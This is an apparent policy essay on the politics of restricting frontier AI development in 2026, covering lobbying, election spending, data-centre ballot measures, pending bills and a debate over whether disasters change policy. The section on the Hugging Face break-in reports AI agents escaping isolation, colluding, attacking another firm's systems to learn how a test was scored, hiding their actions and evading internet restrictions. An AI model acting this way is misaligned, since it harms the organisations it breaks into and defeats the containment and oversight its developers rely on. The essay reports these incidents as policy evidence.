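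Cloud firms have a similar problem with buildings and equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this money goes to data centres, which can run models as well as train them, so they would still be partly useful if frontier development halted. A ban on using AI would leave many of them nearly idle.

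Business users are far more numerous, but most have less at stake. About 22 per cent of American firms used AI in 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cited in August. In a McKinsey survey published the same month, only 37 per cent of respondents said AI had affected their operating profits. A firm that sees no effect on its profits is unlikely to hire a lobbyist to oppose a restriction.

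But many users already have lobbyists. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Software and services companies employed about 30 per cent of them, and the rest worked for industries such as health care, finance, manufacturing and defence. The count overstates the effort, because a single mention of AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles was enough to qualify, and some of these lobbyists may want stricter rules. Still, a ban on using existing models would face opponents with experience lobbying Congress, most of whom would have much less reason to fight a halt to frontier development.

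Unlike the other losers from a restriction, governments would also have to pass it. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and said the United States was well ahead of China. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses human abilities. A government that sees AI as a race would give up its lead by halting only its own companies, so how much it expects to lose depends on what other countries do.

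### Who would gain

A halt to frontier AI development is mainly meant to lower the risk of a catastrophe, so most of the people who would benefit belong to the diffuse public in Olson's theory.

Other groups that might benefit have more specific complaints, but a halt to frontier development would help them less. A translator losing work to models already on sale would gain little from a rule against better ones. Writers and artists who object to developers training models on their work would gain more from a ban on all new models, though existing models would still compete with them. People who live near data centres worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution, so a halt would help them only if it reduced construction.

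The narrowest restriction therefore has the fewest opponents, but it also offers the least to unions, writers' guilds and neighbourhood associations, which are the easiest groups to organise because they already exist. The campaign against human cloning had the same difficulty, since abortion opponents did not want the narrow ban that scientists could accept. A campaign to halt frontier AI development has to attract people who fear a catastrophe, or persuade the existing groups to accept a halt as a first step.

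Developers may themselves gain from a restriction if they fear losing out to rivals by slowing down alone. Suppose two developers would each lose $5 billion if both slowed down, but either would lose $20 billion if it slowed down alone. A company that valued the extra safety at $10 billion would not slow down alone, but it would gain from a rule that bound both.

Several industry leaders have said they would support slowing AI development if others did the same. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly backed an attempt to slow down, provided that other countries did too. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The statements may be sincere,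 but they commit the speakers to little, because the condition may never be met.

### Patients, customers and future users

Opponents of a halt can argue that it would also harm a diffuse group, the patients and customers whom later inventions would have helped. Roll Call reported that even Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who co-wrote a bill to ban superintelligence, told reporters he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

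Suppose a one-year halt to AI development would delay by a year treatments that save 50,000 American lives annually. Then 50,000 people would die because of the delay. If the halt also lowered the chance of an event that kills all 340 million Americans by one in a thousand, it would save 340,000 lives on average. If it lowered the chance by one in 10,000, it would save 34,000, and the halt would do more harm than good. People who agree about the medical benefits can still disagree about the halt, because nobody can measure the reduction in risk accurately enough to distinguish one in a thousand from one in 10,000.

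The economic estimates are not much firmer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, calculated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that, $561 billion, was extra tax revenue the group expected from faster adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Those assumptions imply that a halt would cost far more, since it would slow AI much more than the state laws do.

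Future users of AI have richer allies than future users of cultivated meat had. Anthropic and OpenAI may keep only a small part of the value they create, but the total is so large that their share still pays for lobbyists. They are imperfect allies, because they would also defend a profitable model that did its customers no good.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight. The amounts on the companies' disclosure forms add up to only $5.79 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

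These sums are large by Washington standards but tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic reported $2.11 million, a rate of about $8.4 million a year, or roughly one dollar for every $7,700 of its revenue. It could spend far more if Congress came close to passing a halt. The wider industry already spends more. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, more than 100 organisations hired AI lobbyists for the first time, according to Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026).

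Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, have taken opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, which wants stricter rules, followed a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, was therefore wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

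| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| **Spending on the 2026 elections** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Congressional candidates backed** | 48 | 17 |
| **Winners at the first count** | 41 | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's better record does not necessarily mean it had more influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge reports that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, and thinks the networks retreated as AI became unpopular.

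The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law and was one of the group's most prominent opponents. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, but he lost. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees protested so strongly afterwards that Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million to Leading the Future.

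Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so her defeat is weak evidence about the politics of AI. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). About $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race.

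Neither network campaigned for a halt, and NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI. A candidate who wanted to stop frontier training probably couldn't have expected much help from Public First, even though some of its donors warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rivalry between the networks therefore gives supporters of disclosure rules a rich ally, but supporters of a ban still depend largely on volunteers, politicians and small campaign groups.

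AI company employees are the most surprising of these volunteers, because they often own shares in their companies and Olson's theory would predict that they oppose a ban. In July 2026, employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, several endorsed the bill to ban superintelligence, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Wilson's purposive incentives, the satisfaction of serving a cause, better explain the few who support a ban. They have influence because the companies compete to hire them.

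### What voters want

In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it helped, according to NDTV Profit. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56 per cent in the same poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI has received far more attention than gain-of-function research ever did.

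The second question combined AI with data centres, so the answers don't show how many voters were thinking about a catastrophe and how many about their electricity bills. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, said people mentioned utility bills and data centres almost every time, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Politicians could satisfy voters worried about bills without limiting AI. One proposal in Congress would make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households, and Anthropic listed it among the measures it had lobbied on, according to Infobae. If it passed, it might remove much of the public anger without restricting frontier training.

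Public opinion has already changed what some politicians say. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Both cases, reported by NDTV Profit, fit Culpepper's finding that business loses power as an issue becomes prominent. But almost anyone can support "guardrails", so there is still plenty of room for disagreement about what the rules should be.

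### Local campaigns against data centres

Opponents of data centres have won the clearest victories over the AI industry. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers give slightly different totals because they count different measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approves large industrial projects.

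Many of the measures were milder than outright bans, though most headlines called them bans. The most common kind in the Midwest capped a project's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some limits lasted only 180 days. But voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, banned data centres outright with more than three-quarters of the vote, according to Engadget. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

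Mother Jones reports that a campaign group, Data Center Resistance, claims technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, though nobody seems to have checked the figure. In Colorado's 2018 fracking vote, the industry outspent its opponents by at least 20 to 1 and won. One likely reason the results differed is that many people in Colorado depended on drilling, while few residents of a town voting on a proposed data centre would lose a job if it were rejected.

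Local opponents also avoid most of Olson's problem. A few thousand people live close enough to a proposed site to worry about noise or their water supply, and they can meet in one hall. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so their supporters did not need approval from a committee or a governor.

These votes are weaker evidence that Americans would accept a halt to AI development. A town that bans a data centre gives up some tax revenue and construction work, but its residents can still use every AI model on the market. The developer can also build somewhere else. If enough places refused, building would become slower and more expensive, which might slow the training of new models but would also delay ordinary computing.

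Owners of existing data centres could profit from such limits. National Law Review notes that they would face less new competition and might charge higher rents. They have not been prominent supporters of the campaigns so far, but Yandle's theory suggests they might become less eager to oppose the limits.

Politicians have tried to connect local anger about data centres to the case for restricting AI. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate (2026)). The bill would use organised opposition to data centres to press for AI restrictions, which have few organised supporters. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also opposes data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so the opposition extends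 beyond the left.

### Which AI bills have passed

Legislatures have been much more willing to make developers disclose what they are doing than to forbid it.

| | Main provisions | Type | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 1047** | Safety plans, audits, the ability to shut a model down, and no release where the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Duties and a conditional prohibition | Governor vetoed it in 2024 |
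| **California SB 53** | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Disclosure | Law since 2025 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Safety plans and incident reports | Mainly disclosure | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| **White House accord** | Internal controls, board oversight and outside audits | Voluntary promises | Companies signed in September 2026 |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Transparency, audits and incident reports | Disclosure and audit | Pending in the House |
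| **AI Data Center Moratorium Act** | No new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law | Moratorium | Referred to a Senate committee |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | No superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI | Prohibition and moratorium | Proposed in September 2026 |

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. A year later he signed SB 53, which left out SB 1047's conditional prohibition and mandatory audits. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53. The theory would predict this sequence, but Newsom's objection was reasonable and may have been his real reason for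 the veto.

Developers have had less success asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to get a similar result with an executive order in December 2025. The order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and cut some broadband money for states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law overrides certain state AI rules.

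The pressure may have worked in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 despite the technology industry's request for a veto.

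The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as a compromise. In June, its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). After the election, Trahan published a plan that would keep stricter state laws in force, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The National Governors Association has also asked Congress to let states keep their authority over how people use AI, while Washington handles national and international risks (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

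Sanders and Casar's bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is the most ambitious. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

The bill's wording could cover much more than the narrow halt it resembles. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say existing models already do. According to Roll Call, it would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive humans. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing during the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A strict regulator could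 therefore apply the ban to models that people already use, which would give those users a reason to join the opposition. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Steinhauser's group praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban.

The election made stricter rules more likely, but a ban would still have to get through the Senate and past the president. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Even if every Democratic senator supported a ban, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to pass a bill. Trump opposes sweeping federal control of AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and about 290 representatives. Many Democrats would probably not vote for a ban either.

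The ban with the best prospects is aimed at China. A revised bill would permanently prohibit American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips there, and the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. The obvious loser would be Nvidia, which had successfully lobbied Trump a year earlier to allow some of these sales. It lost ground in November 2026, after a large customer was accused of supplying restricted chips to China. As with the car makers in 1966, a scandal brought a rich company's quiet victory to public attention. But this ban is meant to protect America's lead in AI, so many people who would oppose a halt at home support it.

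### Why developers support some rules

Olson and Stigler's theories can explain why a developer would pay for a campaign to regulate itself. The rules that developers have supported mostly concern disclosure, audits and incident reports. If such rules cost Anthropic $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 per cent of its revenue, while a ban on selling its models would eliminate all of it. A company that expects some kind of law has good reason to help write a cheap one. The September accord cost companies even less, because they promised to regulate themselves and nobody can enforce the promise in court.

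Stigler would add that the rules may keep out competitors, since $20 million a year would ruin a new company with revenue of $15 million. This explanation does not fit the FRONTIER Act very well, because the Act covers only developers that train extremely large models, and a newcomer would be exempt until it had raised a great deal of money. The industry's campaign against state laws is a better example of self-interest. A single national standard would save money for every company that sells across the country, especially if the standard were weak.

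OpenAI has also been lobbying for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information, according to Infobae. Companies may need this protection to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, or to agree on a slower pace of development. A slower pace would also let them spend less and face less competition, so the request is consistent with both concern for safety and a wish to form a cartel.

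Anthropic's position is harder to explain by money alone, since Public First supports stricter rules than the industry as a whole wants. The company may hope to be known as the safe choice, or may expect strict rules to hurt its rivals more. Its leaders may also believe what they say about the risks. Some of them have talked about those risks for years, including when doing so brought them little business.

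Yandle's test was whether a company lobbied for a rule before it passed, and Anthropic did so for disclosure. No large developer appears to have lobbied for a binding rule that would stop its own training whatever its competitors did. Several companies paused some of their work after the incidents of 2026, but they set the terms and could end the pauses on their own. Some leaders say they would slow down if others did. A much better test of that would be whether they helped pass a bill that ordered all the companies to stop and had a real chance of becoming law.

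## Does the history of gain-of-function research show that AI development cannot be restricted?

Campaigners who want to restrict AI have long disagreed about whether a disaster would persuade governments to do so. In October 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it probably would not. The "warning shots" in the title of his post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), are harmful or alarming events that show a danger is real before the worst happens. His main evidence was that governments had not banned gain-of-function research even after a pandemic.

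### Soares's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The pandemic was a warning shot. It cost trillions of dollars and, by Soares's count, tens of millions of lives.
2. Gain-of-function research was an easy target. Soares described the economic forces behind it as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful".
3. Despite serious efforts by campaigners, governments did not ban it.
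4. AI is a much harder target, because enormous economic forces favour building it quickly and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. Governments will therefore probably not respond well to a warning shot from AI.

This argument concerns what to expect and does not show that restriction is impossible. Soares accepted that people could still hope for a good response if they could explain why sensible advisers would have more influence in 2041 than in 2021. One possible explanation was that they would hold senior posts by then. He had some sympathy for this idea but doubted that good advice makes much difference to governments.

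One commenter on the post questioned the first premise. Officials mostly believed that the virus came from animals, so they had no reason to see the pandemic as a warning shot about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that governments had also neglected vaccine development, even though vaccines protect against natural viruses too. His reply shows that governments prepared badly for pandemics in general, but not how they would respond if everyone agreed that a particular laboratory or AI company had caused a disaster.

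The third premise depends on how hard people had tried to get a ban. Another commenter asked whether effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many AI safety campaigners, had put much work into one. In *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a discussion of whether to campaign for such a ban as practice for AI bans, a participant vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity experts saw easier ways to make progress. If few people campaigned, we can learn less about governments from the lack of a ban, but we may learn something about the campaigners, who will have to choose their targets well in AI policy too.

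### Can governments fail at an easy task and manage a harder one?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said he had heard only one viable counterargument, which is that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one. On this view, COVID-19 is just one example, and there might still be a 10 per cent chance that governments will behave sanely about AI. He asked for cases where governments had handled something harder, and tentatively suggested the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons.

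Neither the Y2K bug nor the ban on biological weapons is a very strong example. Nobody wanted the bug, so nobody opposed fixing it. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards.

Another commenter offered nuclear weapons as a better example, because they have spread slowly even though many countries had strong reasons to want them. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who posts as LawrenceC, agreed that limiting their spread was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research. He attributed this success to the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted to stop the spread and had the power to coerce smaller countries. But the two superpowers kept their own nuclear weapons, whereas a worldwide halt to frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China,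 the countries most able to enforce it on others.

In the same discussion, Kaj Sotala recalled a simpler explanation from Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who had found that things are easy to ban when hardly anyone cares about having them. The examples Sotala remembered were chemical weapons, which are not very effective in modern war; CFCs, which had good substitutes; and human cloning.

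"Easy" is too strong for some of these cases. The United States took 22 years to stop producing CFCs for refrigeration, and Congress never banned human cloning, although hardly anyone wanted cloned babies. The rule also risks being circular if we decide that nobody really wanted a thing only after a ban on it succeeds. Still, the rule fits most of the cases well, and it supports Soares's pessimism, since a great many people want AI.

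Chan broadly agreed with Soares but gave several reasons to be more hopeful about AI. Far more effective altruists were working on AI policy than on pandemics, and they would get better at it. He compared them to California's campaigners for new housing, who won little at first but a lot ten years later. Governments already knew how to do some of what AI campaigners wanted, such as imposing sanctions. They also took AI more seriously than COVID-19, partly because they saw it as a matter of national security.

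The last reason could equally support the opposite conclusion. Another commenter replied that a government worried about national security might try to build dangerous AI before China did. Physicists warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, and it eventually decided to build them. Chan conceded that AI research is more useful and more profitable than many of the military technologies governments have failed to ban.

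### Would a disaster change the developers instead?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had never expected much from governments. He hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of companies already sensitive to the risks, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought one would lead to more research on controlling AI and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques, but he did not think it could replace that research.

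Two commenters put numbers on their hopes. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot unlikely, at less than 10 per cent. But if one occurred, he gave an 80 per cent chance that the world would put more resources into safety and become more cautious, and then a 70 per cent chance that this would be enough. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought a warning shot much more likely but expected less from it. He multiplied four rough guesses:

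- 75 per cent that a warning shot happens
- 50 per cent that safety advocates have a good plan for it
- 35 per cent that they have enough influence to carry out the plan
- 5 per cent that the plan then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen

The result is about 0.66 per cent. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Lifland considered only worlds that were otherwise heading for disaster. Even so, most of the disagreement is about what happens after the event, and past warning shots can help us judge that.

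A more optimistic post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, argues that COVID-19 is the wrong comparison because most people saw the pandemic as a natural event with no industry to blame. It says a better comparison is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. No deaths were conclusively linked to the accident, but the post says the regulation that followed made new plants uneconomic. It argues that AI research would nearly shut down if people could blame a large technology company for millions of deaths.

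The Three Mile Island accident worsened the decline of American nuclear power but did not start it. Utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The accident mainly affected plants that had not yet been built. The government never banned nuclear power, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985. One commenter on the post agrees that a large AI disaster would bring strong regulation but expects small disasters to come first and to have much less effect.

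Even a large disaster might lead to the wrong policy. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers might then argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. But politicians can also use a disaster to do what they already wanted. The page gives the example of the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, partly in response, though Iraq had little to do with them. A minor AI accident might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already wanted one.

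### Why some disasters change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that policy changes when three things come together: people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. A disaster can open a "policy window" by drawing attention to the problem, but the window may close before anyone has drafted a proposal.

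In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and which the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects on policy depended heavily on who was already organised. Earthquake scientists and engineers used each new earthquake to press for safer buildings. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed disaster relief.

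The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a useful case for AI because the oil industry had many defenders. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills. In March 1989 the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and 17 months later Congress passed a law that increased companies' liability and phased out single-hulled tankers. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final version. But the law still let companies ship oil, and a ban on shipping it would have been much harder to pass.

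Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, reached a conclusion close to Birkland's in *Regulation cannot be written in blood alone*. She argues that an event works as a warning shot only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care by tampering with their machines. Hospitals first blame power cuts and faulty software, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest. She therefore thinks campaigners should do the same work of persuasion whether or not they expect a disaster.

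### What the 2026 funding ban changes

As late as August 2025, If Anyone Builds It described gain-of-function research around the world as "largely unfettered", though it noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the work. Since the American funding ban of July 2026, Soares's third premise is no longer quite true. A government did act against the research, and the pandemic was probably part of the reason.

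Soares could fairly reply that he was writing about global bans, and the American policy does not bind other countries or stop privately funded experiments. It also came more than six years after the pandemic began. In mid-2020 OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a model that could write plausible paragraphs but often became incoherent. By July 2026 the company's agents could break into another firm's computers. If governments took as long to respond to a warning shot from AI, the models they restricted might be very different from the ones that had alarmed them.

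The method would also be hard to apply to AI, because it worked through federal grants, and private companies pay for most frontier AI. A president who wanted to halt frontier AI development would need a law or some other leverage over the companies, such as control of chip exports or government contracts. So the funding ban is good evidence that governments can act against a small field that depends on them, but weak evidence that they can stop a rich industry.

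### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 provide a more direct test. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR said the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests.

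The companies responded within weeks. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI had begun a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about six weeks after admitting the breach. It was the first model the company had rated "critical" for hacking ability. On September 20, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, and the company announced a much wider pause in training and testing its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests,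 according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

These pauses fit Hubinger's hope that a warning shot would change how the big developers behave. Shelving a finished model probably cost OpenAI a lot of money. But each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume, and fear of lawsuits or new laws may have influenced those decisions as much as safety concerns did.

Members of Congress also reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, began trying to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The Act already went further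 than requiring audits and incident reports. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development in the face of "an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which prompted it. The bill applies to companies that spend more than $100 million on computing to train a system and earn at least $500 million a year by offering it to others. They would have to be able to shut the system down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after certain incidents. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that incidents count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.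 In late November the bill was still in committee.

Most of the other official responses were inquiries. Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026)), and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026)). The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, but senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the large developers, though it had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Axios. The day before the hearing, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

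After the November election, leading House Democrats asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond (Lau and colleagues). If it works, the caucus could prevent some of the confusion Elmore describes.

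The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments plan to share methods for testing models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

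The American treasury secretary said Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Trump told other leaders at the same gathering that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A warning system would be useful in a crisis, but neither country has agreed to stop building anything.

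By early December 2026, the breach had led to no binding federal limit on AI development. This supports Soares only weakly, because fewer than five months had passed. Congress took 17 months to act after the *Exxon Valdez*, and the Congress elected in November does not meet until January.

### How much can one or two cases show?

The table compares the four events.

| | Harm | Who was to blame | What followed |
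|---|---|---|---|
| **Three Mile Island, 1979** | No confirmed deaths | The operator, equipment maker and regulator | Stricter rules for nuclear plants |
| **Exxon Valdez, 1989** | 11 million gallons of oil spilled | Exxon | A law on liability and tanker design after 17 months |
| **COVID-19, 2020** | Millions of deaths | Disputed | An American funding ban on some research after six years |
| **Hugging Face, 2026** | Unauthorised access to one company's systems | OpenAI, by its own account | Company pauses, inquiries and proposed laws within five months |

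The deadliest event led to one of the slowest responses, and the two quickest rule changes followed accidents with an obvious culprit. This supports the view that a disaster clearly caused by an AI company would bring tougher rules than the pandemic brought for virologists. However, neither accident led to a ban on the industry responsible. The Hugging Face incident also had an obvious culprit, but the harm was so limited and technical that most people had little reason to feel threatened. No AI company has clearly caused many deaths, so we don't know how governments would respond if one did.

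Commenters on Soares's post also argued about how much one could conclude from the gain-of-function case. Vaniver said that failing at things that seem easy is surely evidence of being unable to do things that seem hard. Mau agreed that it was some evidence, but rightly said that this was a much weaker claim than saying policy probably cannot succeed.

Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that governments are capable of restricting AI after a warning shot. Suppose you also think that capable governments would still have had a 60 per cent chance of failing to ban gain-of-function research by 2022, because governments are slow, and that incapable ones would have had a 95 per cent chance. Learning that they failed should lower your estimate to about 21 per cent. If you also think capable governments were twice as likely as incapable ones to adopt the 2026 funding ban, your estimate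 should rise again, to about 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, a single case should change your estimate only modestly.

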